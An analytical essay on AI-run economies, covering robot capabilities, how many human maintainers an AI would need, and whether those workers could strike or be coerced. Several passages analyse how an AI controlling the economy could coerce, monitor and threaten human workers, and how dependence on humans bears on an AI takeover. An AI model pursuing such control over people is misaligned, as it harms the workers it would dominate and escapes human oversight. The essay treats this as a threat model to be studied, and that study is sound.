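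Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, treats the fall in labour's share and the need for a global tax as separate claims. A fall in labour's share does not by itself make a society unequal. If everyone owned similar shares in the AI companies, they could all live on dividends even after wages became irrelevant. The tax is a response to today's very unequal ownership.

The cost of supporting everyone would not be the main difficulty. Laine's earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, describes a scenario in which American billionaires give 1 per cent of their wealth to people in other countries. With that share, they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 once their wealth had doubled 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase. This might not take long if the economy doubled every few months. Whether those in control would make or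 continue such payments is a separate question.

### The aristocracy's example

Owning capital at the start may not be enough to keep it. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) considers a peaceful transition that begins with people owning all the capital. They could live off the income from it, contributing little while AI did the work. Millidge thinks this is possible, and perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view, but does not expect it to happen by default if AIs compete with one another.

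Millidge compares humans who would live on the work of AIs to Europe's landowning aristocrats. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocrats owned nearly all the capital, controlled politics and lived mainly on rent. But as industry grew, power passed to people who had started with much less.

Trammell and Patel's reasoning suggests how the human share of wealth could shrink without theft or revolution, even as people became richer. They expect most wealth to end up with the most patient savers. If an AI could own property, it might spend almost nothing on itself and reinvest the rest of its income for centuries, while people spent their dividends on houses and holidays.

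This depends on AIs being able to own wealth or control it in practice. The industrialists had property rights, but the critic of gradual disempowerment saw no competitive pressure to give AIs any. A law against AIs owning property would help, but it would have to cover people who hold property on an AI's behalf and companies that no person really controlled.

Two responses to Millidge question how much such a loss would matter. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the comparison to describe a peaceful future in which people and AIs share power. In a discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a commenter argues that aristocrats were never a single class with a common interest. A landowner who sold a field to a railway company might have profited greatly from the industry that was weakening the aristocracy. That explains why nobody stopped the change,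 and suggests human owners would not stop a similar one. But landowners' grandchildren could still find work as lawyers, while people who lost their capital to AIs might not.

### An income without indispensable work

A person can have an income without working and still not be subordinate to anyone. Retired people in democracies live on pensions and savings, and few would say that others rule them. They can vote, go to court and move house, and no official can stop their pensions to punish them for complaining about the government.

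Republican political theory offers one way to judge whether the rest of the population would be in the same position. It holds that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person treats them kindly. Cordelli (2026), in *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, summarises a radical version of this view before proposing a different critique of capitalism. In the radical version, owners dominate others because they control their labour and because people without property have to work for owners in order to survive.

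A guaranteed income would remove that pressure, since people could refuse a bad employer, and in that respect they would be freer than most workers are now. But if a few people or AIs controlled the machines that produced nearly all income, they might be able to threaten people with stopping the payments, as employers can now threaten workers with dismissal. Legal protection for the income would help only if the courts were independent of whoever owned the machines.

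Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if labour loses its importance. They argue that people can have power because they are able to destroy things, as well as because they are needed to make them, and that many may keep the first kind of power when they lose the second. They also suggest that a society could find new ways to give its citizens enough power to demand a say in its laws, much as people who once got fit through their work now have to go to a gym.

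This is the least convincing part of their case. They don't describe a system that would give ordinary people enough power to make a government listen but not enough to cause a disaster. A population that could threaten great damage would also give its rulers a reason to watch and disarm it.

A person with a secure income and a vote that can change the government is a citizen, even if nobody needs her work. If elections continued but the elected government could not change what the AI or its owners decided, she would belong to the subordinate population, even if her income had doubled.

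## How many human workers an AI economy would need, and for how long

In the managed-role scenario, an AI society keeps human maintainers only while machines cannot do their work. Estimates of how long that will last range from about five years to forever, and estimates of how many people would be needed range from a few thousand to hundreds of millions. Most of these figures are guesses, but simple arithmetic connects them, and evidence from 2026 about robots makes some seem more plausible than others.

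### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that AI might become self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not would within ten. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI to first reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, if it hasn't already. Parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Those steps would take roughly five years, leaving about five more for machines to take over the mines, power plants and chip factories. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. AI companies are already automating their own work, and they could take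 over any part of the supply chain that lagged behind.

Lee expects that once someone builds a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies. He bases this forecast on machines he has reported on, such as the Starship delivery robots he watched at George Mason University six years ago. The robots were boxes on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They needed no major breakthrough, and Starship has grown a great deal, but they still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profit margins slowed them down.

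The engineers in Lee's examples were human, so the examples are weak evidence of how fast a much more intelligent AI could develop a robot. They are better evidence that a robot can work well and still spread slowly, because even a very good design has to earn more than it costs to maintain. Cotra's date for the physical work depends on her date for AI research. If AI research takes ten years longer than she expects, the rest of her forecast would be delayed by about ten years too.

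### Tens of millions of people, or thousands

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee does not object to the figure. Thirty million people would be less than 0.4 per cent of the world's population. By this estimate, the people who maintain AI are already a small minority, although they rely on many others for food, medicine and schools.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how few human workers an AI economy could need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain a reasonably large AI population with only thousands of people to do the work the robots can't. Lee suggests tens of millions of people for a society that AI runs through cameras and earpieces, though he later says he doesn't know whether the number is in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

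Lee also gives a reason to doubt that an AI would rely on very few human maintainers for long. An AI that needed only a thousand human-like bodies could use poor robots that broke down once a week, and keep repairing or replacing them. This would be a minor expense at that scale, but a serious problem for an economy that needed a hundred million robots. The human workforce might therefore shrink gradually to a fairly low number and then disappear quite suddenly.

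### Working out the headcount

The number of workers an AI economy employs depends on three quantities:

Workers = output × labour per unit of output × share of the work not automated

Suppose 100 data centres each require the work of 1,000 people, counting everyone from miners to repair crews. That is 100,000 workers. If machines take over 99 per cent of the work, only 1,000 workers are needed. But if the economy then grows a hundredfold, to 10,000 data centres, it needs 10,000 × 1,000 × 0.01 workers, which is 100,000 again.

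The next table applies the formula to Cotra's guess, taking 30 million as the number of people needed now. The percentages refer to the work those people still do.

| Share automated | Today's output | 10 times today's output | 100 times today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 million | 30 million | 300 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
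| 99.99% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

If output did not grow, machines would have to do 99.99 per cent of the work to reduce the workforce to a few thousand people. If output rose a hundredfold, they would have to do 99.9999 per cent. If output doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times higher after ten years, and even 99.9 per cent automation would leave the workforce at roughly its present size.

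Labour per unit of output can also fall. If direction by AI raised each worker's output sixfold, as Davidson and Hadshar's estimate implies, the number of people needed would fall from 30 million now to 5 million, before robots took over any of the work.

Repairs have the opposite effect. Suppose a robot does a job as fast as a person, but needs an hour of a technician's time for every 50 hours it runs. People must then still do 2 per cent of the original work until machines can repair one another. In the example with 30 million people, this would leave 600,000 technicians.

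The formula also assumes that a hundred sites that each need a hundredth of a worker could share one person. Lee points out that the sites are too far apart to share workers, because the mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and people need holidays. If the supply chain had 20,000 such sites, it would need 100,000 workers even if each had almost nothing to do. An AI could reduce the number by sending out travelling crews, closing some sites or letting people operate robots remotely, but it would have to accept longer breakdowns or redesign its supply chain.

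An economy can employ more people than it needs to survive. In the table, an economy with 100 times today's output and 99 per cent automation employs 30 million people. If most of them stopped work, it could shrink to today's size and carry on with 300,000. Growth could therefore keep many people in work without making the AI equally dependent on them.

### Hands

The strongest reason to expect an AI economy to need human workers for a long time is the difficulty of replacing the human hand. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, writes that researchers developed the parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that move together and apart, in the mid-1960s. It is still the dominant robot hand, and the German company Schunk sells more than a thousand varieties. Laboratories have built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks nobody has made any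 that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial use.

Several companies hope to avoid this history by letting robots learn from recordings of people at work. Brooks doubts that the recordings contain enough information. Speech recognition systems learned from sound only after engineers had cut it into short frames and separated its frequencies, drawing on decades of telephone research into which parts of a voice a listener needs. A video of someone's hands shows where the fingers go but almost nothing about how hard they press, and people who train robots by remote control also get little force or touch feedback. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's guess that these methods are precise to between one and three centimetres, which is enough for folding a towel but far too imprecise for many repairs.

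Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to match people's manual work within decades. He has an interest in saying so, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid companies for investment. Elon Musk has the opposite interest, because Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, but he agrees that the problem lies in the hands. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk named the hand as the main difficulty in the robot's design on a call with investors in October 2026. The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does.

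If Cotra is right that control software is the bigger obstacle, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Denain and Rivière offer some support for this, noting that software has often made up for limited hardware and that Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. Such redesign would be much easier in a new factory than on an old telephone pole.

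### What robots could do in 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that one research firm counted 19,100 shipments and another counted more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put the country's shipments above 40,000. Companies also disagree about what to count. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, objects to its rival Agibot counting robots on wheels.

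Even the lowest of these counts is higher than the roughly 16,000 that Denain and Rivière estimate for all of 2025. Counterpoint Research, which counted 22,000, expects more than 50,000 for the full year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. That would mean production is doubling about every seven months.

Most of these robots do little of the work that an AI economy would need. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports Counterpoint's breakdown by use: 33.6 per cent for entertainment, 27 per cent for research and producing training data, 19 per cent for guiding visitors in public places, 12.8 per cent for manufacturing and 4.9 per cent for logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together took about 3,900 robots in six months. Smart Analytics Global, which produced the lowest count, puts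 industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent, but its commercial category may well include guides and performers. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* reports the 70 per cent figure and adds that relatively few robots yet do economically valuable work.

One of the best-documented trials took place at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over eleven months, a robot called Figure 02 worked for more than 1,250 hours and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. That is about 26 hours a week and one part every 50 seconds. The robot did the same task throughout, in a space prepared for it, while the people around it moved between tasks and dealt with anything unexpected. Humanoid robots slow down or stop when a part or its position changes. According to AutoSpies' *Walking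 And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*, a BMW logistics executive said of the company's latest trial that the robots are "still slower than humans".

General-purpose control models are meant to deal with such changes. Figure, which made BMW's robot, tested one in 30 homes that were new to its robots. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

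This is a company's account of its own product, but the improvement is large, and it suggests that recordings of people help robots cope with unfamiliar places more than we would expect from Brooks's argument. However, the tasks need little force or touch. Holson gave folding towels as an example of something a robot can do by sight alone, so the result doesn't show that a robot could refit a bearing. Completing 56 per cent of repairs would also not be enough to keep a power station running for long.

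Cotra expects progress in physical work to resemble progress in language. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but AI learned to converse, code and write essays at about the same time, once companies trained one model on a very broad range of text. If physical skills also arrive together, electricians, miners and chip-factory technicians could all become replaceable within a few years of one another. In that case, robots that can do only one job in 2026 would be poor evidence of what robots could do in 2032.

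### How many robots, and how long they last

Tesla began making Optimus on a high-volume line in California in October 2026. Its shareholder update describes the robots as "the first production-quality bots we've built", according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that the update doesn't give a price or the number built. The line could eventually make a million robots a year, but Musk says that reaching this rate will take at least a year because parts of the design are still changing. He expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Lambert reports that Tesla must first solve problems with the AI, the hardware and reliability, which includes making sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month.

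Wear matters as much as production, because the number of working robots is roughly the number made each year multiplied by the years each one lasts. Factories that made 10 million robots a year could keep about 830,000 at work if each lasted a month, or 50 million if each lasted five years. Extending a robot's life from one month to five years would therefore increase the workforce as much as having 60 times as many factories.

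Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production of humanoid robots could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. New factories take six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Reducers, the high-precision gears that turn a motor's speed into force, would run short first, since current supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Given these limits, they think annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Smart Analytics Global, which does not assume such a leap in ability, forecasts 500,000 in 2030.

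If production reached 5 to 10 million a year in 2030 and then doubled annually, factories would have made a few hundred million robots by the end of 2035, so manufacturing alone does not rule out Cotra's ten-year forecast. The forecast is less plausible if robots become capable five years later, because factories might then have made only several million by her date. Cotra and Lee disagree about dates partly because they disagree about how many robots are needed. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so several million could still be enough, while Lee thinks replacing people would take at least 100 million.

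Robot factories would also need workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, not counting those who make the components. Robots could take over some of this work. In September 2026, the Chinese company UBTech opened a plant where its own robots help make more robots, with a planned capacity of over 10,000 a year. People still work there, and the company has not disclosed how much of the work the robots do, according to MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026).

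### What chip-factory workers know

The unwritten expertise of chip-factory specialists is called tacit knowledge. Lee assumes that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and that people are there mainly to fix machines, sometimes at night. If he is right, the remaining workers are few compared with the factory's output but unusually hard to replace.

The interviewer, Clara Collier, says that attempts to move chip production to the United States face a shortage of people with the right training. Lee suspects that the difficulty of passing on expertise is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of workers. Cotra replies that demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, and that this strain adds to the incentive to train AI on this expertise.

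Learning by trial and error, Cotra's other suggestion, would be slow in a chip factory, because a wafer can take months to pass through it and a mistake may show up only at the end. But an AI in the managed-role scenario would face an easier problem than the one in Lee's thought experiment, in which every employee vanishes overnight. The AI would still have the specialists, so it could record what they did, ask them why, and compare thousands of their repairs. Tacit knowledge is a strong reason not to kill these workers suddenly, but a much weaker reason to expect that the AI would still need them in 20 years.

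### Routes that need no humanoid

A robot can replace a human worker without looking like a person. Brooks himself expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots called humanoids that look like neither people nor today's machines. Factories could also use more of the specialised robots they already have. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, roughly 35 times the number of humanoids, although production of arms has been doubling only about every eight years.

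Lee expects this route to leave people with the last few per cent of the work. An AI that could rebuild whole factories might reduce that share further by moving machines closer together and making parts that a simple gripper could replace. Existing mines, cables and power stations would take longer to change, so human jobs would probably last longest in the oldest infrastructure.

Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might invent tiny, partly biological machines instead of relying on robots, and limits on robot hands or gear supplies would not apply to them. She finds it hard to argue that the probability of this is very low. If it happened, the number of human workers needed could fall from millions to none with little warning, and robot production figures would not have helped predict the drop.

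### Scarce skills and spare hands

In the managed-role scenario, the maintainers are a skilled minority. Based on the figures above, they would probably be a minority, since even 300 million workers would be about 4 per cent of the world's population. Whether they would be skilled depends on what people still contribute once an AI can work out what to do.

| Remaining job | What the person contributes | Could most adults do it with an AI's instructions? |
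|---|---|---|
| Carrying parts to a fixed robot, or unloading a driverless truck | Mobility and grip | Yes |
| Swapping a failed part in a server or robot | Access and ordinary dexterity | Usually |
| Assembling robots in a factory | Dexterity and some training | Yes, after a short course |
| Welding, or wiring in a cramped space | Practised hands | No |
| Tuning a chipmaking machine | Experience of that machine | Not until the AI has learned it |

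Most of these judgements are rough, but Denain and Rivière support the one about assembly. They say that most jobs in a robot factory don't require very advanced skills, and that workers could train during the year or so it takes to build the plant.

If an AI diagnosed the fault, an electrician would still be better than an untrained person at working safely near live cables, but many simpler repairs would no longer need an electrician. Even a severe shortage of electricians today would therefore not prove that an AI economy would need as many as today's economy does.

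Scarce knowledge would probably lose its value before scarce manual skill, because an AI can copy what it learns to every factory at once, while each robot hand has to be built. The maintainers would look most like a skilled minority at the start, when the AI still depended on chip specialists and experienced engineers. Later they might be a small group of skilled manual workers and a much larger group of unskilled ones. If robots then took over simple carrying and loading, as they have begun to do at BMW, the larger group would shrink and the skilled share would rise again.

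### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots there are and what they can do. Lee is particularly interested in cost and repairability, while Cotra wants a graph of how fast robot hands are improving. She also wants to know whether robot hands are bad because nobody knows how to make a good one, or only because making one isn't yet profitable. If $100 million could buy an excellent hand, mass production might make it cheap. If no amount of money could buy one, that would support Lee's view.

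Lee and Cotra would draw different conclusions if robotics progressed rapidly without producing many humanoids. Lee would take it as a sign that people remained essential for the last few per cent of each job. Cotra would look only at whether machines of any shape were taking over more of the AI production stack. If general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next couple of years, she would move her forecast for the robot route to a later date.

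The most useful measurement would be a map of the whole AI production stack, listing what people and machines do at each stage. Cotra wants to know how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and to track that number over time. Whether the systems need a million people or a thousand matters a great deal to her, because if they need only a thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough for an AI takeover. Companies could supply much of the data by publishing how long their robots run between failures and how many hours of human work each repair takes.

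Even with such data, it would be hard to tell when machines could first manage alone. Planned Obsolescence points out that nobody would bother to hand AI research over to AI that was only barely adequate, since people would still do the job much better. Similarly, a power station's owner has no commercial reason to send everyone home for a month to see what fails. But such a trial at one site, with staff ready to step in, would show more about the need for human workers than another year of shipment figures.

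## Whether the remaining workers could be coerced or could bargain

An AI economy that had automated 99 per cent of its physical work could still depend on hundreds of thousands of people. They might get much of what they wanted by threatening to stop work, or they might be forced to work under guard. Both have happened to indispensable workers before. In 1889 a coal miners' strike shocked the German emperor into supporting labour reforms. Caribbean sugar planters needed their workers just as badly, but kept them as slaves.

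### Coal, oil and choke points

In *Carbon democracy*, Timothy Mitchell (2009) argues that coal gave workers political power partly because of how it was transported. Before coal, energy came mostly from crops, wood, wind and water spread across the countryside, and no group of workers could cut off much of it. By the end of the nineteenth century, industrial countries depended on coal from a few large fields. It reached the cities through a small number of mines, railways and ports, where workers could stop the supply.

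Miners also worked largely unsupervised. Traditionally, a pair of miners cut coal in their own underground chamber and decided where to dig and how much coal to leave standing to hold up the roof. In many of their strikes, miners were defending this independence against machinery, longer hours or more dangerous methods. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as workers in major industries did on average.

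British miners began a strike involving 260,000 people in March 1890, on the day the German emperor's international conference on labour standards opened. Miners later formed alliances with railwaymen and dockers so that they could stop work in several of these industries at once. Mackenzie King, a labour expert whom the Rockefellers hired after the massacre of strikers at their Colorado mines in 1914, warned that stopping the mines and railways could paralyse a country more effectively than a wartime blockade. Mitchell thinks this threat helped push industrial owners into accepting welfare programmes and votes for all, which made workers less militant.

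Oil weakened the threat of strikes. It comes up under its own pressure, so producing the same amount of energy takes fewer workers, and they stay above ground, where managers can watch them. Pipelines replaced many of the railwaymen. If workers struck at one oilfield, tankers could load at another. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree with a single trunk, and the oil network to an electrical grid, where the flow can switch to another path. After the Second World War, American planners sent scarce steel to build a pipeline across Arabia, partly to weaken Europe's coal miners.

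Oil workers still found some choke points, but holding one did not always protect them from coercion. In 1948 strikers in Iraq shut down K3, a pumping station where the pipelines to Haifa and Tripoli divided. K3 also supplied fuel to other pumping stations, and the union posted guards to stop any fuel from leaving. After two weeks, the company surrounded the site with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the strikers' food. The strikers set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah and their leaders went to prison.

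Mitchell's evidence explains how strikes worked better than it shows how much they contributed to democracy. Cities, political parties and wars also changed who could vote, and he does not claim that a fuel determines a country's politics. But his comparison gives good reasons to ask where people in an AI economy would work, who could watch them, and how easily their employer could bypass them.

### Data centres, power grids and chip factories

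A single data centre is more like an oilfield than a coal mine. Few people work there, cameras can cover most of the building, and an AI with spare capacity elsewhere could move its computing. A strike would also take effect more slowly than in a coal mine, where production stops the same day, because working servers keep running when technicians stop replacing failed ones. If 1 per cent of the servers failed each week, about 90 per cent would still work after ten weeks.

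Repair workers can still have a great deal of power if enough machines depend on them. Iraq's Communist Party concentrated its railway organisers at the Schalchiyyah workshops in Baghdad, where the railways kept their main stores and did all their repairs. According to a historian whom Mitchell quotes, closing the workshops for 10 to 15 days would have stopped every train in the country.

Electricity is closer to coal, because a data centre stops once its supply and backup run out. The people who operate power plants or deliver their fuel could therefore do damage quickly. But a grid usually has several plants and transmission routes, so strikers would have to shut down enough of them to exhaust the spare capacity.

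Advanced chip factories are the tightest bottleneck, because few exist and their specialists are hard to replace. But a strike there would take effect slowly, because chips last for years. If an AI's chips worked for five years on average and it replaced them at a steady rate, a three-month stoppage would reduce its computing power by only about 5 per cent. A strike would stop the AI economy from growing long before it shut anything down.

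| Where people stop work | When the AI loses capacity | How it could get around the strike |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre | Gradually, as parts fail | Move computing to another site |
| Many power plants, or their fuel supply | When reserves run out, perhaps within days | Use batteries or other plants |
| The only workshop for an essential part | When the spares run out | Stockpile parts or redesign the machine |
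| Advanced chip factories | Over months or years | Use existing chips for longer |

These are rough judgements, and an AI that expected trouble would prepare for it. It could stock more spare parts, train two groups to do the same job, or build where workers had no history of strikes. The oil companies behind the Trans-Arabian Pipeline moved its planned terminus from Haifa to Lebanon in 1946. They gave Palestine's uncertain future as the reason, but Mitchell suggests strikes at the Haifa refinery may also have mattered.

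### Why scarcity can lead to serfdom

Scarce workers can demand more, which also gives employers more reason to stop them leaving. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar used this idea to explain serfdom. Where land is plentiful and workers are few, a landowner has to pay a peasant nearly everything the peasant's work produces, because another landowner will offer more or the peasant can farm alone. The landowner therefore gains a great deal if the government ties peasants to the land. Where workers are plentiful, wages are already close to what people need to survive, so landowners gain little from coercion.

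The strong form of Domar's hypothesis is that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but not all three. Which two a country has depends on its politics. For the maintainers, the equivalent of free land would be somewhere they could live well without the AI's permission. If such places existed, the AI could keep the maintainers only by paying them well or preventing them from leaving.

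VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* sets out an objection from other historians. After the fourteenth-century Black Death, land became plentiful relative to workers, yet serfdom declined because peasants could move to vacant farms. In Eastern Europe, however, later falls in population came with harsher serfdom. We therefore cannot predict how employers will behave from scarcity alone.

### The employer's problem

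*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) explains both outcomes with a model of one employer and one worker. The employer can pay the worker, punish her, or spend money on "guns", the paper's term for ways to make it worse for her to refuse the job. Examples include hiring armed guards, confiscating identity documents, and buying influence over the courts. Guns lead her to accept terms she would otherwise reject.

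Her effort, *a*, is the probability that the job succeeds. In the contract that suits the employer best, she receives pay *w* if it succeeds and punishment *q* if it fails. The employer chooses *a*, *w*, *q* and the level of guns, *g*, to maximise:

a(Px − w) − ηχ(g)

Here Px is the value of a successful job and ηχ(g) is the cost of guns. The employer faces two constraints:

- aw − (1 − a)q − c(a) ≥ ū − g. Taking the job must be at least as good for her as refusing it. c(a) is the cost of her effort, and ū is what she could get elsewhere before the employer's threats reduce it.
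- w + q = c′(a). The difference between success and failure must be large enough to make her choose that level of effort. c′(a) is what a little more effort costs her.

Suppose an employer makes refusing a job $10 worse for a worker. It can then cut her pay for success by $10 and keep her working as hard by making the punishment for failure $10 worse. The employer saves an average of $9 a job if she succeeds nine times in ten, but only $5 if she succeeds half the time. Threats are therefore worth more to employers who want a lot of effort, and a more productive employer is worse to work for. The opposite is usually true when workers are free to leave.

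Better alternatives raise the least a worker will accept and lead her employer to demand less effort and use fewer threats. A shortage of workers increases coercion only if it raises the value of their work by more than it improves their alternatives. If a shortage makes a technician's day of work worth $50 more to her employer, coercion falls if rival employers raise their offers by $80, but rises if she has few other options and they improve by only $10. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain why serfdom grew harsher in Eastern Europe. Western Europe was buying Eastern grain, and the East had few strong cities to which serfs could escape.

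The escape route matters even more if employers are all alike, because in the model a worker who runs away may end up with another coercive employer. Each unit of coercion in the economy lowers the value of running away by one unit if the chance of that is one half, and by nine units if the chance is nine in ten. *Manna*'s shared performance records, which follow a dismissed worker to the next employer, have a similar effect.

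An AI that ruled the whole economy could close off nearly every alternative to working for it, and robot guards might make it easy to threaten workers. Its direction could also make workers much more productive without making them more valuable to anyone who lacked the AI. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, all three changes increase coercion. The AI would even have a reason to keep life unpleasant for people without useful work, since a maintainer who refused an order would probably have to join them.

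The model leaves out strikes, because each employer deals with one worker at a time. It also leaves out competition between employers to recruit workers, which is reasonable for serfs tied to an estate but not for electricians choosing between rival AI companies. The model is therefore useful for predicting what happens after people lose the right to leave, but not whether maintainers would lose that right.

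### Effort and care

Coercion works better for carrying rocks than for tuning a chipmaking machine. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) distinguishes work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. A supervisor can see whether someone is digging and can use pain to make them dig faster. But fear makes careful work harder, and a supervisor may not notice a careless job until much later.

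In mines that used both free and forced labour, such as those at colonial Potosí, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. Rowing fits this pattern more closely than the image of the galley slave suggests, because the better arrangement of oars needed skilled rowers.

Workers can also do more damage when they handle fragile or expensive things. Fenoaltea estimates that a slave in the American South could easily damage buildings, tools, animals and other property worth about $200, a quarter of the slave's price. A slave in a Roman vineyard might tend vines that had cost about five times as much as the slave. People who repair chipmaking equipment handle machines worth many years of their pay.

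Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer another explanation for the same pattern. In their model, a worker who becomes more useful to a coercive employer suffers more coercion, so she has a reason to avoid skills that only this employer can use and to learn ones that would help her elsewhere. She would therefore avoid learning one factory's machines in detail, or hide that knowledge once she had it.

Neither explanation implies that skilled workers must be free. In *Slavery and Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts*, Rihll (2021) writes that Greek and Roman slaves did much highly skilled or careful work, and that their owners motivated them with rewards and the prospect of freedom. An AI might likewise give its best technicians good houses and the promise of early retirement, but no say in how it governed. These technicians would fit the managed-role scenario better than a chained workforce, because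 they could do the difficult repairs.

Employers can also change the work to make coercion easier. According to the National Humanities Center, owners of plantations that used gang labour divided cultivation into simple tasks that an overseer could supervise minutely. An AI could divide repairs into simple steps and supervise them through cameras and earpieces. It could diagnose the fault itself, tell the worker to remove four bolts, watch her do it, and test the new part before she left. The job would then require much less judgement, but it would still require manual skill.

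### The price of not being watched

A supervisor who cannot see everything has to give workers a reason to behave when nobody is looking. Suppose a worker gains *e* by shirking and her employer catches her with probability *p*. If she loses *L* when that happens, her expected loss is p × L. She will work properly only if this is at least as large as her gain, so:

L ≥ e/p

Suppose a worker could gain $50 today by skipping an unpleasant inspection, and otherwise expects to keep her job for another 250 working days. If dismissal is the only penalty, the job has to be enough better than her next best option that she would lose *L* if she were dismissed.

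| Chance of catching her | What she must stand to lose | Extra pay needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $20.00 |
| 10% | $500 | $2.00 |
| 50% | $100 | $0.40 |
| 100% | $50 | $0.20 |

The last column shows the premium over what she could earn elsewhere. A camera that raises the chance of catching her from 1 to 50 per cent cuts that premium from $20 a day to 40 cents. Skilled workers often earn more partly because few other people can do the job, but some of their pay may also be an incentive to stay honest where nobody can check their work. Monitoring would remove that incentive pay even if their skills remained scarce.

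A ruler who can punish people does not need to pay the premium. The threat of a month in prison could deter a worker as effectively as the loss of $5,000, so poor monitoring protects workers only if something limits the punishments. But harsh penalties work badly when the supervisor makes mistakes. Suppose the AI catches 10 per cent of people who skip an inspection but also blames 5 per cent of those who did the inspection, because the machine broke down anyway. Shirking then raises a worker's chance of punishment by only 5 percentage points, so the loss needed to deter her rises from $500 to $1,000.

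The possibility of sabotage can make it expensive again to keep workers honest. An angry technician might value hurting her employer at $500. If the damage appears months later and has thousands of possible causes, the AI might have only a 1 per cent chance of tracing it to her. To deter her, getting caught would have to cost her $50,000, equal to a premium of $200 a day for 250 days. Threatening her with something worse might deter her, but it could also make her angrier and so increase the value she places on causing the damage.

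The employer has to consider how much damage a worker could do, as well as whether punishment would deter her. If a technician could ruin $10 million worth of chips, and bad treatment raised the chance that she did so in a given year by one in a thousand, it would cost the employer an average of $10,000 a year. Treating her better would save money if it cost less than that. A worker who could break only a $20 part would not have this protection, because the same added risk would cost the employer an average of two cents a year.

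Better sensors would weaken this protection too. An AI could compare each repair with thousands of others, have a second person inspect it, or test the machine before using it for anything valuable. The threat of sabotage would remain most useful where tests are slow and many accidental faults look like sabotage, as is unusually true of chip production.

### Software as a supervisor

Companies already use software to do part of a supervisor's job, a practice called algorithmic management. A ride-hailing app chooses which driver to offer a trip, collects passengers' ratings and can suspend a driver's account. A warehouse worker's scanner can record how long each item takes to pick. This supervision is cheap and runs all day, so it can raise the chance of catching a slow worker to nearly 100 per cent.

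Monitoring software is much better at measuring speed than care. A scanner records when someone put a glass in a box, but not whether they wrapped it well. If the software rewards only what it records, workers have a reason to rush the wrapping. AI that understood video could judge more of the work, but it would still have trouble detecting a bad seal that looked perfect and failed a year later.

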